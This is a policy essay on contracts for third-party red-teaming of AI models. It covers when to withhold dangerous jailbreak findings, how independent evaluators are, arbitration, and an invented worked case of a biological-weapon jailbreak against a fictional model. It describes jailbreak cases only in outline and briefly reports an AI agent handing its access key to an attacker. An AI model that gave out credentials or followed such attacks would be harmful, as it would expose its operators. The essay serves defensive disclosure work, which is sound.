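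The last consideration is how much publication would help defenders, which depends partly on how many of them need the details. If six safety teams need an attack prompt to improve their filters, the tester can send it to them privately, and little is lost by not publishing it. If the flaw lies in a common way of connecting chatbots to company databases, thousands of businesses may need the technical details to check their own systems, and publication may be the only way to reach them.

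No formula combines these considerations, as the 12 to 6 vote suggests. The contract can require the reviewer to write a sentence or two on each. Another specialist could then see where they disagree with the reviewer, and the tester could publish most of the reasoning even if the material stays private.

### What can nearly always be published

In December 2011 the board tried to separate the conclusion from the method, and the same division works for most AI findings. The public can nearly always know that a flaw exists, how severe it is and whether the developer has fixed it. The method, meaning the prompts, the full outputs and any technical detail that would let someone repeat the attack, may have to stay private.

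For example, a tester could report that a model gave useful help with a biological weapon in 10 of 200 attempts, that a specialist confirmed the danger, and that the model gave no such help in another 200 attempts after the developer added a filter. A customer learns far more from these numbers than from the word "fixed". The customer can also see how limited the claim is, because zero successes in 200 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who reads the report learns that an attack worked before the filter was added, but not how to carry it out.

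Occasionally, even the bare fact of a finding reveals too much. Before the bird flu papers, scientists didn't know whether H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals. Fouchier announced that it could at a conference in Malta in September 2011, three months before the redaction request, so other laboratories knew by then that the experiment was possible. News that somebody has broken a chatbot's safeguards reveals much less. But if a filter fails whenever the user writes in a particular language, naming the language would reveal the attack. The tester could report that the filter has a serious gap and give the details after it is fixed.

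### Transluce's exception as a working clause

Transluce's disclosure policy has a short exception that is close to a clause other testers could use. It lets Transluce withhold information that "would foreseeably cause more harm than benefit" if disclosed, especially for models with public weights and other systems where patching the flaw isn't feasible.

| What a clause must settle | Transluce's exception | What a contract could add |
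|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Details for making dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, child sexual abuse material, and content that mainly helps malicious actors | Attacks on essential services |
| Test | More foreseeable harm than benefit | Written answers on each of the six criteria |
| Who applies it | Transluce | A reviewer named at signing |
| Who still receives the details | Affected developers and providers, in some cases | Named contacts, including a government institute |
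| Review | No date | A fixed date, with release unless the reviewer renews the restriction |

The exception includes a catch-all and doesn't mention trade secrets. Transluce has separate exceptions for personal data and for keeping its test prompts fresh, so it can't easily pass off one reason for withholding as another. Transluce can reasonably apply the test itself when it studies a public product without a contract. Under a contract, the developer would want a say, and a neutral reviewer is the safest way to give it one.

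The contract should have separate instructions for child sexual abuse material. In many countries, possessing or sending it is a crime, even for research, so a tester can't simply store it and forward it to the developer. The instructions should be to stop and report it through the route the law provides.

### Looking after withheld material

Withholding a dangerous output only helps if the tester can keep it safe. METR has published an unusually detailed account of its precautions. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted even within the organisation, and begins document and chat-channel names with the level. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating that model can see its outputs. Staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews and learn about less obvious leaks, such as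 a calendar entry visible on a meeting-room screen, or a denial that lets a listener work out the truth by elimination.

These precautions didn't prevent the two attacks of 2026. According to METR (2026), the March theft began when a researcher without access to sensitive material ran AI agents through a web application whose login check had silently failed. An attacker asked one of the agents for its access key, got it, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR didn't notice sooner because its own tests routinely use enormous amounts of computing. Copying a single file of weapon instructions would leave much less evidence.

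The May incident is more relevant to withheld findings. METR ran a public website for reading test transcripts, and a bug in it could have given outsiders access to unpublished results. The website's database was supposed to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but somebody had accidentally included some sensitive outputs. When METR learned that it was being targeted by attackers, it shut down nearly all its public services. It restored the transcript website a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher later reported the bug and received a reward. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug first.

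The risk of misfiling grows with the amount of material. If staff put one file in 500 in the wrong place, a tester who holds 1,000 dangerous outputs should expect to misplace two, while one who holds ten will probably misplace none.

METR's published categories for company data also have a gap, because they mostly reflect how secret the model or the company's information is. From least to most sensitive, they cover published data, unpublished results from public models, outputs from private models, and companies' confidential information. If a public model with its ordinary safeguards produced working weapon instructions, the output would fall into the second-lowest category. METR calls the scheme simplified and may well handle such a case separately. Other testers who copy it should add a label for dangerous content that applies whatever model the content came from.

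The contract should limit how many copies of the full output exist and who can open them. An encrypted computer with no network connection is safer than a shared drive. The developer usually has a second copy in its logs, which more people may be able to search, so the same limits should apply there. Once the developer has fixed the flaw and the tester has confirmed the fix, they can often destroy the full output and keep a description, the specialist's judgement and a digital fingerprint. They could no longer recheck the original evidence, but disputes over the exact wording of a weapon recipe should be rare.

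### Export control and nuclear secrecy

Agreeing to withhold a finding can affect whether US export controls apply to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts research results that scientists intend to publish and are free to publish. If they accept limits on publication, the exemption can lapse until those limits expire or are lifted.

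Under the rule, researchers keep the exemption if a sponsor reviews their paper only to protect patents or to remove proprietary information that the sponsor supplied. It has no such exception for a private agreement to withhold a dangerous method. A tester could therefore let the developer check a report for its own secrets without losing the exemption, but could bring part of the report under export control by promising to withhold an attack.

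Whether export-controlled material needs a licence depends on the subject, the destination and the recipient. Sending the material to a developer abroad can count as an export, and so can showing it to a foreign colleague inside the United States, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Some commercial red teaming may never have qualified as fundamental research. The parties should have a lawyer check the list of recipients before testing, or they may promise in the contract to share a finding with people who can't lawfully receive it.

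The rules for nuclear information are stricter. The US Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their materials unless the government has declassified it. The restriction applies from the moment the information exists, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". It is unclear how far this binds private people who work something out for themselves. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, though its author had no access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on the question.

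A chatbot's answer about nuclear weapon design could raise the same problem. A private tester often can't tell whether the answer is right, and an expert with a security clearance might reveal a secret just by confirming it. Testers should therefore leave detailed nuclear questions to government specialists, as Anthropic has done since 2024 by working with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. If a model gives such an answer during another test, the tester should stop, avoid copying or forwarding the answer, and call an agency contact named in the contract.

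### The case against withholding

Secrecy can hide negligence. In 1947 an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission told staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", though neither risk concerned national security.

A court case from the same period is more ambiguous. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and three of the victims' widows sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the claim of secrecy without reading the report. In 2000 a victim's daughter found the declassified report, which described maintenance failures and said little about the equipment. A federal appeals court later declined to reopen the case because even the limited technical detail might have been sensitive at the time. A report can contain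 both real secrets and embarrassing facts, and outsiders can't tell how much of each it contains until they read it.

An AI developer could use a dual-use clause in the same way. Suppose a tester warns the developer about a jailbreak in March, the developer does nothing, and it still works in September. The method may be dangerous to publish, but that doesn't justify withholding the dates. The clause should expressly let the tester publish the date the developer learned of the flaw, what it did in response, and the date the repair worked.

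Reviewers also have a reason to be too cautious, because they will be blamed if someone uses an approved passage in an attack, but probably nobody will ever know if they withhold a harmless one. Publishing how many passages each reviewer examined and how many they withheld would help a little, since a reviewer who withheld 95% of them would have to explain why.

Even when everyone is honest, withholding can fail because attackers may find the method themselves, leaving defenders who weren't told about it less prepared. The bird flu papers have been public since 2012 without any known attack based on them. This suggests that the gloomier predictions were too confident, but it is weak evidence that publication was safe. Such attacks are so rare that publication could easily have raised the risk without one happening in that time.

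Restrictions also tend not to end by themselves. In the United States, many classified historical records are automatically declassified after 25 years, with exceptions, but restricted nuclear information has no such date. AI findings lose much of their sensitivity far sooner, when developers retire the affected models or the technique becomes widely known. A restriction that was justified at first may, within a year, protect only the developer's reputation.

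Withholding is still usually the better first choice when the danger is grave and the reviewer is unsure, because the tester can publish later but can't undo publication. The clause should then make continued secrecy require effort. It could require the reviewer to renew each restriction in writing every six months, with reasons, and let the tester publish the material if the reviewer misses the date. Working instructions for weapons of mass destruction should be exempt from this automatic release. If the reviewer misses the date for those, the decision could pass to a second reviewer.

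## Who can hold the parties to the terms?

A tester can have all the rights described so far and still be afraid to use them. The developer usually chooses the tester, often pays it and can end its access, so a tester that publishes an unwelcome finding may lose the client even if it was entitled to publish.

A repeat client can be worth far more to a tester than the fee for one test. Suppose a developer pays $200,000 per engagement and invites the tester back 90% of the time. The tester can expect nine more engagements (0.9/0.1). If a critical report cuts the chance of the next invitation to 50%, and the chance returns to 90% after that, the expected number falls to five (0.5 × 10). The tester loses $800,000 in expected fees, even if the developer keeps every promise in the contract.

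### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator directly. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, will lead red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

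Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks the money should come from pooled or government funds, but is paying for the evaluation itself because neither exists yet.

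The fee may matter less than Accenture's other business with Anthropic. Accenture earns money by helping companies and governments adopt AI, and Stanciuc notes that it already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture has revenue of about $70 billion a year and could easily survive losing the evaluation work, but a finding that scared customers away from Claude might also hurt its consulting. On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter stating that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that condition.

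A month later Anthropic published its own test of independence, under which evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably too big to depend on Anthropic, so it may well pass. The test is too narrow, because an evaluator can have a lot to lose without being dependent.

Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, because they are paid by the companies they check. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, and it approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed American companies they audit. It also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying the auditor.

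AI developers could copy the second rule without waiting for a law. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which already elects a majority of the board, might serve this purpose. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the trust can demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports but had not asked for one. An audit demanded by the trust would at least not depend on managers wanting it.

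### Is METR independent enough?

When Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, he named METR as an example and compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks the necessary independence, staff and authority.

Gyges questions METR's independence, first citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify an auditor in that position. METR refuses cash from AI companies for its services but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges says is worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND Corporation programme that the grant-maker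 Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, where its former chief executive now works. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. Many of them grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support the evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies had the same links to the groups that assessed them.

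Neither critic shows that funding changed a finding, and it isn't obvious which way funding would bias the findings. Gyges fears that METR will go easy on Anthropic. But many of the donors Bak-Coleman describes also worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, so they might welcome an alarming report as much as a reassuring one. Readers still have reason to be wary of the links, since they can't see whether a conflict of interest affected a judgement.

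Bak-Coleman quotes METR's test for conflicts of interest, in which staff write down the full details and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". It's a good question, but METR answers it for the outsider. If METR published the details with each report, readers could answer it themselves.

In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it did not intend to claim that it was "providing meaningful oversight or accountability", but it was writing about its early pilots, so this doesn't answer Gyges's criticism of the new arrangement. METR's conduct since is a better answer, because an evaluator that was only trying to please Anthropic would not have acted as METR did. In October it published a harsh review of Anthropic's risk report that Anthropic could have vetoed, and in November METR told readers that Anthropic had removed most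 of its best evidence.

Having a small staff limits what METR can check, but less than it seems to. METR has about 35 employees, by Gyges's account, and Anthropic has thousands. Six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If 5% of a company's safety decisions broke its own rules, a random sample of 60 decisions would have about a 95% chance of including at least one violation. If only one decision in 1,000 did, the chance would be about 6%. A small team that draws its own sample can therefore find common failures, but it would probably miss a rare one, which may be the kind that leads to a catastrophe.

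Gyges is most convincing on authority. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave. METR's team also works on equipment that Anthropic supplied, so it could lose its notes if it lost access. A contract for embedded work should let the tester keep its own secure copy of the evidence behind its findings.

### Why testers rarely go to court

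The usual remedy for a broken contract is a lawsuit, which works poorly for testers. Courts mostly compensate for lost money, and a tester may lose very little when a developer wrongly blocks its report. The people endangered by the flaw have lost more, but they aren't parties to the contract and usually can't sue under it. A judge might order the developer to allow publication, but would rarely force it to keep working with a tester it no longer wants.

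Testers also have practical reasons not to sue. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, so a tester could spend $300,000 to win $50,000. The case might take two years, and the developer may have retired the model by then. Other developers might hesitate to hire a tester that sues its clients.

Developers have more to gain from suing, because they can claim that publication destroyed a valuable secret, or simply that it broke the contract. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a former CIA officer had to give up his earnings from a book because he hadn't submitted it for review as he had agreed. For the purposes of the case, the government accepted that the book contained no classified information. A company's contract doesn't have the same standing as an agreement with the CIA, but ignoring a review clause may still be risky for testers even if their report reveals no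 secrets.

It therefore matters which side would have to sue. If the contract forbids the developer to "unreasonably withhold consent", a tester who gets no consent has to sue and prove that the refusal was unreasonable. If the tester may publish unless the arbiter has upheld an objection by day 30, a developer that still objects has to persuade a judge to stop publication. Both clauses are meant to protect the tester, but the second works for a tester who cannot afford to sue. The developer should also promise to pay the tester's defence costs if the developer sues and loses.

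### A named arbiter

An arbiter can settle a dispute in days instead of years. The reviewer who decides whether a passage is too dangerous to publish could also rule on trade secrets, but the two decisions require different knowledge. A specialist in biological weapons may not know whether a training method is already common in the industry. The contract can name one person for each decision, and a substitute in case either is unavailable or has a conflict of interest. Both sides should pay the expected fees into an account at signing, so neither can stop the process by refusing to pay.

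For trade secrets, the parties could borrow a method that American baseball has used for salary disputes since 1974. Each side submits a final offer, and the arbitrator must choose one of them. In an AI dispute, the offers would be edited versions of the disputed passage. Suppose the passage describes how a filter works and reports that it misses 30% of dangerous requests. A developer that asks to delete the whole passage risks losing to a tester who offers to remove the description of the design but keep the miss rate. This gives each side a reason to ask only for what it can defend. The method is less suitable for dangerous passages, where the arbitrator should be free to choose a safer text than either side proposed.

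The contract also has to say how binding the decision is. British construction law offers a useful model. Either party to most building contracts can ask for an adjudicator's decision, normally due within 28 days, and both must follow it until a court or arbitrator rules otherwise. That works for payments, because the loser can recover the money if the decision is overturned. But publication can't be undone, so a developer that loses should have a few working days to ask a court to intervene before the tester publishes.

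Courts in most countries will enforce the result of formal arbitration, but the process is usually private. Unless the contract lets both sides announce the outcome, a developer could lose every dispute about redaction without readers learning that it had tried to redact anything.

### Fees and access that survive a bad finding

Protecting the current fee is fairly easy. The developer can deposit a fixed sum with a third party, which pays the tester once the tester delivers the report, whatever it concludes. The tester can keep access until an agreed date that leaves time to retest any repair. The developer would still need the power to cut off a tester who leaked data or attacked systems outside the scope, but it should have to give a written reason and let the arbiter reverse the decision within days.

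None of this protects the tester's next engagement, which accounted for most of the money in the example above. A contract can't force a developer to rehire a tester, but it can make dropping one more awkward. When a company listed in the United States dismisses its auditor, it must announce this within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts. The former auditor then writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's version. A red-teaming contract could require the same exchange whenever an engagement ends early or a long-standing arrangement lapses.

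A more thorough solution is for somebody else to choose and pay the tester. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence for this. Factories there had chosen and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and had some readings rechecked by technicians. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

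The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment. Rechecking a smokestack is also easier than rechecking a judgement about whether a model is deceptive. But the experiment supports Anthropic's view that pooled funding would be better than its own arrangement with Accenture. AI developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and an outside body could assign testers from a list of qualified organisations. Purely random assignment would be a mistake where only a few organisations have the expertise.

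### Which document prevails

An engagement can involve half a dozen documents that contradict each other. A tester might sign a non-disclosure agreement in January, then rules of engagement in March that let it publish its results. In April it might accept the terms of a test account, which forbid publishing them. Judges may enforce the latest document, or one with a clause stating that it replaces all the others. Either way, the tester could lose the right to publish even though nobody intended that.

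A tester's own public policy offers little protection, because the developer never agreed to it. Transluce, for example, makes an exception to its 60-day limit for binding agreements that it signs in return for privileged access. Those agreements override the policy, and readers of the policy can't tell which evaluations they cover. The exception is honest, because a policy on Transluce's website can't release it from a contract. The exception would be more useful if Transluce published a list of the engagements in which it had applied it.

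| Document | How it could defeat a right to publish | What the contract should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement | Its definition of confidential information includes test results | The disclosure terms prevail |
| Statement of work | It makes all results the developer's property | The tester can publish whoever owns the results |
| Account terms | They forbid publishing tests of the product | They don't apply to this engagement |
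| Tester's public policy | It has an exception for private contracts | A dated copy forms part of the contract |

The contract can largely protect the disclosure terms with one sentence stating that they prevail over every other document between the parties, including later ones, unless both parties sign an amendment that names the clause it changes. Legal duties to report should override any agreement between the parties, including the disclosure terms.

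### AEF-1 and the Forum's conditions

Small testers have little power to win such terms alone, so a common standard would help them. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, requires a disclosure policy in 5.4, but the policy Transluce wrote to meet that requirement includes the exception for binding agreements. If Transluce has read the standard correctly, an evaluator can comply with 5.4 and still sign a contract that keeps a finding secret.

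The Forum's open letter goes further, and cites AEF-1 as one example of how to turn such conditions into standard terms. It calls for evaluators that no AI company owns or governs, that keep full editorial control, and whose pay never depends on what they find. It also calls for evaluators to publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process. Companies could redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Under the letter's proposals, evaluators would also disclose their methods, the access they had and the broader terms of the evaluation.

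The letter also calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding that evaluators can be confident of keeping after an unflattering result. It calls for prompt, unfiltered communication between evaluators and the company's board, which would give testers a way around managers who block a report. The letter doesn't name anyone to decide whether a redaction protects a critical interest, so a contract based on it would still need an arbiter.

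The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and the heads of several organisations that test AI systems. Those organisations would gain work and bargaining power if companies accepted the conditions. That is no reason to reject the conditions, and accountants would already be familiar with most of them.

The letter doesn't bind any company, and AEF-1 doesn't bind an evaluator's clients just because the evaluator adopts it. The simplest way to give the standard legal force is to attach a dated copy to the contract and state that the standard takes precedence over the non-disclosure agreement.

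### Auditing and the White House accord

In January 2026 a group of researchers proposed a broader system called frontier AI auditing. Independent experts would use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims, then publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on. The proposal has four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could use the level to judge how far to trust a favourable opinion. Current assessments can't offer the highest level because evaluators often have to assume that a company is answering their questions honestly.

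Red teaming would be one of an auditor's tools. If a developer claimed that its safeguards stop requests for help with weapons, the auditor would attack the safeguards and might also check whether staff had switched them off for certain customers. The proposal can't by itself make a reluctant developer take part. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents developers, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to decide when that is.

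The White House Accord on Super Intelligence now puts some pressure on six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each has agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is also to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

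These pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that no date is set for the auditors to finish. None of the five commitments requires auditors to publish anything or gives them the right to do so. A company could keep a full veto over publication, show the report only to its board, and still meet every deadline. Voluntary promises can have some legal force, since the US Federal Trade Commission has treated broken privacy promises as deception, but a company that promised only to hire an auditor has kept its promise once it hires one.

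The December deadline may briefly give testers more bargaining power, because six wealthy companies need an auditor at the same time and few organisations are qualified. It could also help whichever testing firm asks for the weakest terms. Qualified testers would do better to all insist on the same minimum publication rights than to compete by giving them up.

### When whistleblower law overrides a contract

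If other safeguards fail, an individual tester may still be able to report a danger despite a non-disclosure agreement. California's SB 53 bars developers of frontier models from using contracts to stop certain employees from telling the state's attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and from retaliating against them for doing so. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An outside tester, even one with employee-like access, is not the developer's employee and so probably lacks this protection.

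The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects more people but a narrower kind of report. It shields anyone from liability under trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act doesn't expressly bar a breach-of-contract claim. It also may not protect someone who reports the most worrying red-team results, because a developer whose unreleased model can help build a weapon hasn't necessarily broken any law.

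The European Union's rules are broader. Its whistleblower directive covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. A person who reasonably believes that a report is necessary to reveal a breach doesn't violate a confidentiality agreement by making it, and no contract can waive that right. The directive also protects people who go public in some cases, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. As in the United States, though, the report normally has to concern a breach of the law.

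These laws mostly protect individuals, and mostly when they report to an authority. They don't give a testing organisation the right to publish its report, or oblige a developer to hire it again. A contract can fill part of the gap by protecting the organisation and its staff from claims if they report a severe finding in confidence to a named authority, even if nobody has broken the law.

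## How would a full agreement handle one severe finding?

The following case and its companies are invented. Alder, a developer, hires a testing firm called Wren to attack its released model, Alder 3. Wren finds a reproducible attack that gets the model to give real help with biological weapons, and it also works on a model from a second developer, Birch.

Before testing, Alder and Wren signed a ten-clause agreement that names a reviewer and an arbiter, both from outside the two companies. The reviewer, a specialist in biological security, decides what is dangerous, and the arbiter settles everything else. Each has a substitute.

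### The agreement

1. *Scope.* Wren may attack Alder 3 for 30 days, in the version and with the safeguards listed in the schedule, through accounts that Alder supplies. Alder will keep the accounts open for retests until Wren has published its report. Wren may test another company's model only if that company allows it.
2. *Stop.* Anyone working on the test may stop it. Wren will stop developing an answer as soon as it appears to give real help with a weapon. Wren may then measure how often the attack works, on Alder 3 or other models, but will cut off each reply once it is clear whether the model has refused.
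3. *Severity test.* A finding is severe if Wren can reproduce it and it shows a realistic path to serious harm. The reviewer will decide this within three working days of receiving the evidence, and will also decide whether the details would substantially help an attacker. Until then, both parties will assume that the answer to both questions is yes.
4. *Notice.* Wren will tell Alder's security contact within 24 hours of believing that a finding is severe, and will send the evidence once a colleague has reproduced it. Wren may keep back half of its prompts for retests. Alder will tell the government agency named in the schedule within five days of Wren's notice, and Wren may do so if Alder does not. Nothing in this agreement prevents either party from reporting to the authorities.
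5. *Other affected parties.* If Wren has good reason to think that a flaw affects another developer's model, it may describe the attack to that developer without asking Alder, but will leave out Alder's confidential information. If the other developer does not reply within five working days, Wren may contact a body that coordinates responses to such flaws. Wren will not name the other developer in public until that developer has fixed the flaw or 60 days have passed.
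6. *Publication.* Wren may publish its findings once Alder's review under clause 7 is over. If the details would help an attacker, Wren will also wait until a retest shows that Alder's fix works or until 60 days after notice, whichever comes first. Wren need not wait if Alder has no fix to offer. A week after giving notice of a severe finding, Wren may publish the product's name, the date of notice and the last possible day of the embargo.
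7. *Redaction statement.* Alder has ten working days from receiving a draft to remove details of its model's design, its training data or its customers. It may remove nothing else, and silence counts as consent. Wren will publish a statement of what Alder could remove, whether it did so, whether the conclusions depend on the missing text, and whether that text made Alder look better or worse.
8. *Withholding.* The reviewer will read each draft within the same ten days, and Wren will leave out whatever the reviewer judges would substantially help an attacker. The reviewer will give written reasons and reconsider every six months. If the reviewer misses a date, Wren may publish the material, except that decisions about weapon instructions pass to the substitute. Wren may always publish that a flaw exists, how severe it is, when Alder learned of it and whether Alder has fixed it.
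9. *Disputes.* The arbiter will settle any dispute that is not for the reviewer within five working days. If the dispute is over wording, each side will submit a version and the arbiter will choose one. Wren may publish the rest of the report in the meantime. If Alder loses, it has five working days to ask a court to intervene before Wren publishes the disputed passage.
10. *Survival.* Clauses 3 to 9 and Wren's access for retests continue after the engagement ends, whoever ends it. They override every other agreement between the parties, unless both sign an amendment that names the clause it changes. Wren may keep its own secure copy of the evidence.

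A real contract would also cover payment, liability, safe harbour and the storage of dangerous outputs, and a lawyer should draft it.

Some testers already want terms like these. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose that confidentiality agreements cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or once a set period has passed. They also want exceptions for notifying governments and other affected developers. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so the proposal reflects a tester's interests.

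At least one developer has accepted part of this. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic lets anyone report a jailbreak that gets its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks, without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other affected developers and can publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Its programme for jailbreaks involving biological and similar weapons is much stricter.

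### From the stop to the later review

On day 0, a Monday, one of Wren's testers gets an answer that appears to give real help with a biological weapon. The tester stops there, as clause 2 requires. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* recommends deciding beforehand whether testers may keep exploring a severe finding, and clause 2 allows Wren to continue only to measure the finding. Wren tries 40 versions of the attack prompt five times each, and the model starts to help in 12 of the 200 attempts, or 6%.

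Wren tells Alder's security contact on day 1. On day 2 a colleague reproduces the result, and Wren sends the evidence with 20 of the 40 prompts. Alder tells the government agency on day 4. Clause 4 sets all of these steps. Because nobody has come to harm, the incident-reporting laws may not require a report, but Alder's lawyers should check what the company has promised in its own safety framework. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of those commitments, as METR's *Frontier AI regulations* explains.

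Alder objects that the answer only repeats textbooks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that such objections are common, even against established testers, and that developers often grade findings by criteria they don't publish. Under clause 3, the reviewer settles the dispute by comparing the answer with what someone could find in several days of searching. On day 4, the reviewer decides that the finding is severe and that the details would help an attacker. Wren can still mention Alder's objection in its report, and the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter encourages evaluators to share such disagreements.

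Meanwhile, Wren has been testing the attack on Birch's model. Birch's public policy lets outsiders try attacks if they report what they find, so clause 1 permits the test. On day 3 the attack works in 5 of 50 attempts, and on day 4 Wren sends Birch a description under clause 5.

Birch doesn't reply, which also happens in practice. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that a model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. Clause 5 gives Wren another route after five working days. On day 14 it sends a summary, without prompts or outputs, to the CERT Coordination Center through FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that university researchers released in July 2026. Birch answers on day 16 and starts work on a fix.

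On day 8, Wren publishes one line under clause 6, stating that it reported a severe finding in Alder 3 on day 1 and that the embargo will end by day 61. The line does not mention biology. It resembles the early notices in Project Zero's trial, which Willis (2025) announced.

Alder says on day 18 that it has fixed the flaw. Wren retests on day 21, and the attack fails in all 100 attempts with the prompts Alder has seen. It still works in 6 of 100 attempts with the prompts Wren withheld under clause 4, so Alder has blocked the examples without fixing the wider problem.

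The engagement ends on day 30, but clauses 1 and 10 keep Wren's accounts open. On day 35, after Alder has added a broader filter, Wren tries each of the 40 prompts ten times and gets no help in any of the 400 attempts. The true success rate for these prompts could still be as high as about 0.7%, and new attacks might succeed more often. Wren accepts the fix, which ends the embargo under clause 6.

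If the broader filter had also failed, Alder could have asked for more time, but Wren would not have had to agree. Developers keep the same discretion when they report a flaw. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the company may allow extra time when a patch is unusually complex to deploy or the flaw affects unusually many systems.

Wren sends its draft to Alder and the reviewer on day 35. On day 42 the reviewer tells Wren to leave out the prompts, the outputs and the description of the method, because the attack still works on Birch's model. This is a decision about danger under clause 8, so Alder has no say in it.

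On day 47 Alder removes a paragraph about how its filter works, which clause 7 allows. It also wants to delete the result of the day 21 retest, arguing that the failure reveals something about the filter's design. Wren disagrees, and the dispute goes to the arbiter under clause 9. Alder's version leaves out the retest altogether, while Wren's reports that the attack worked in 6 of 100 attempts with unseen prompts but doesn't explain why the filter missed them.

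Wren doesn't have to wait for the decision. It publishes the rest on day 50, with this redaction statement:

> Alder had the right to remove details of its model's design, its training data and its customers. It removed one paragraph about the design of a filter. That paragraph made Alder look neither better nor worse, and the conclusions do not depend on it. Alder has also asked to remove the result of one retest, which makes Alder look worse. An arbiter is considering that request, and the result does not appear here. Wren corrected two dates after comments from Alder.

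The last sentence follows the practice of Jurkovic and colleagues in their October review.

The public summary gives the model version, the 12 successes in 200 attempts, the reviewer's judgement of the danger, the date Alder learned of the flaw and the result of the final retest. It mentions that Wren has told another developer about the flaw, but doesn't name Birch. The Canadian AI Safety Institute wants evaluation reports to let readers judge the quality and limits of the work, so Wren adds that it tested only in English and did not search for new attacks after the final fix. The agency receives the withheld details in a restricted annex.

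The arbiter chooses Wren's version on day 53. Alder has until day 60 to go to court but decides against it, and Wren adds the missing result on day 63. Birch finishes its own fix on day 70.

About six months after the decision on day 42, the reviewer looks again at the withheld material, as clause 8 requires. Both developers have fixed the flaw, and the other developers the reviewer consults have blocked the attack, so the reviewer lets Wren publish the method. The weapon instructions are as dangerous as before, so the reviewer renews the restriction on them for another six months.

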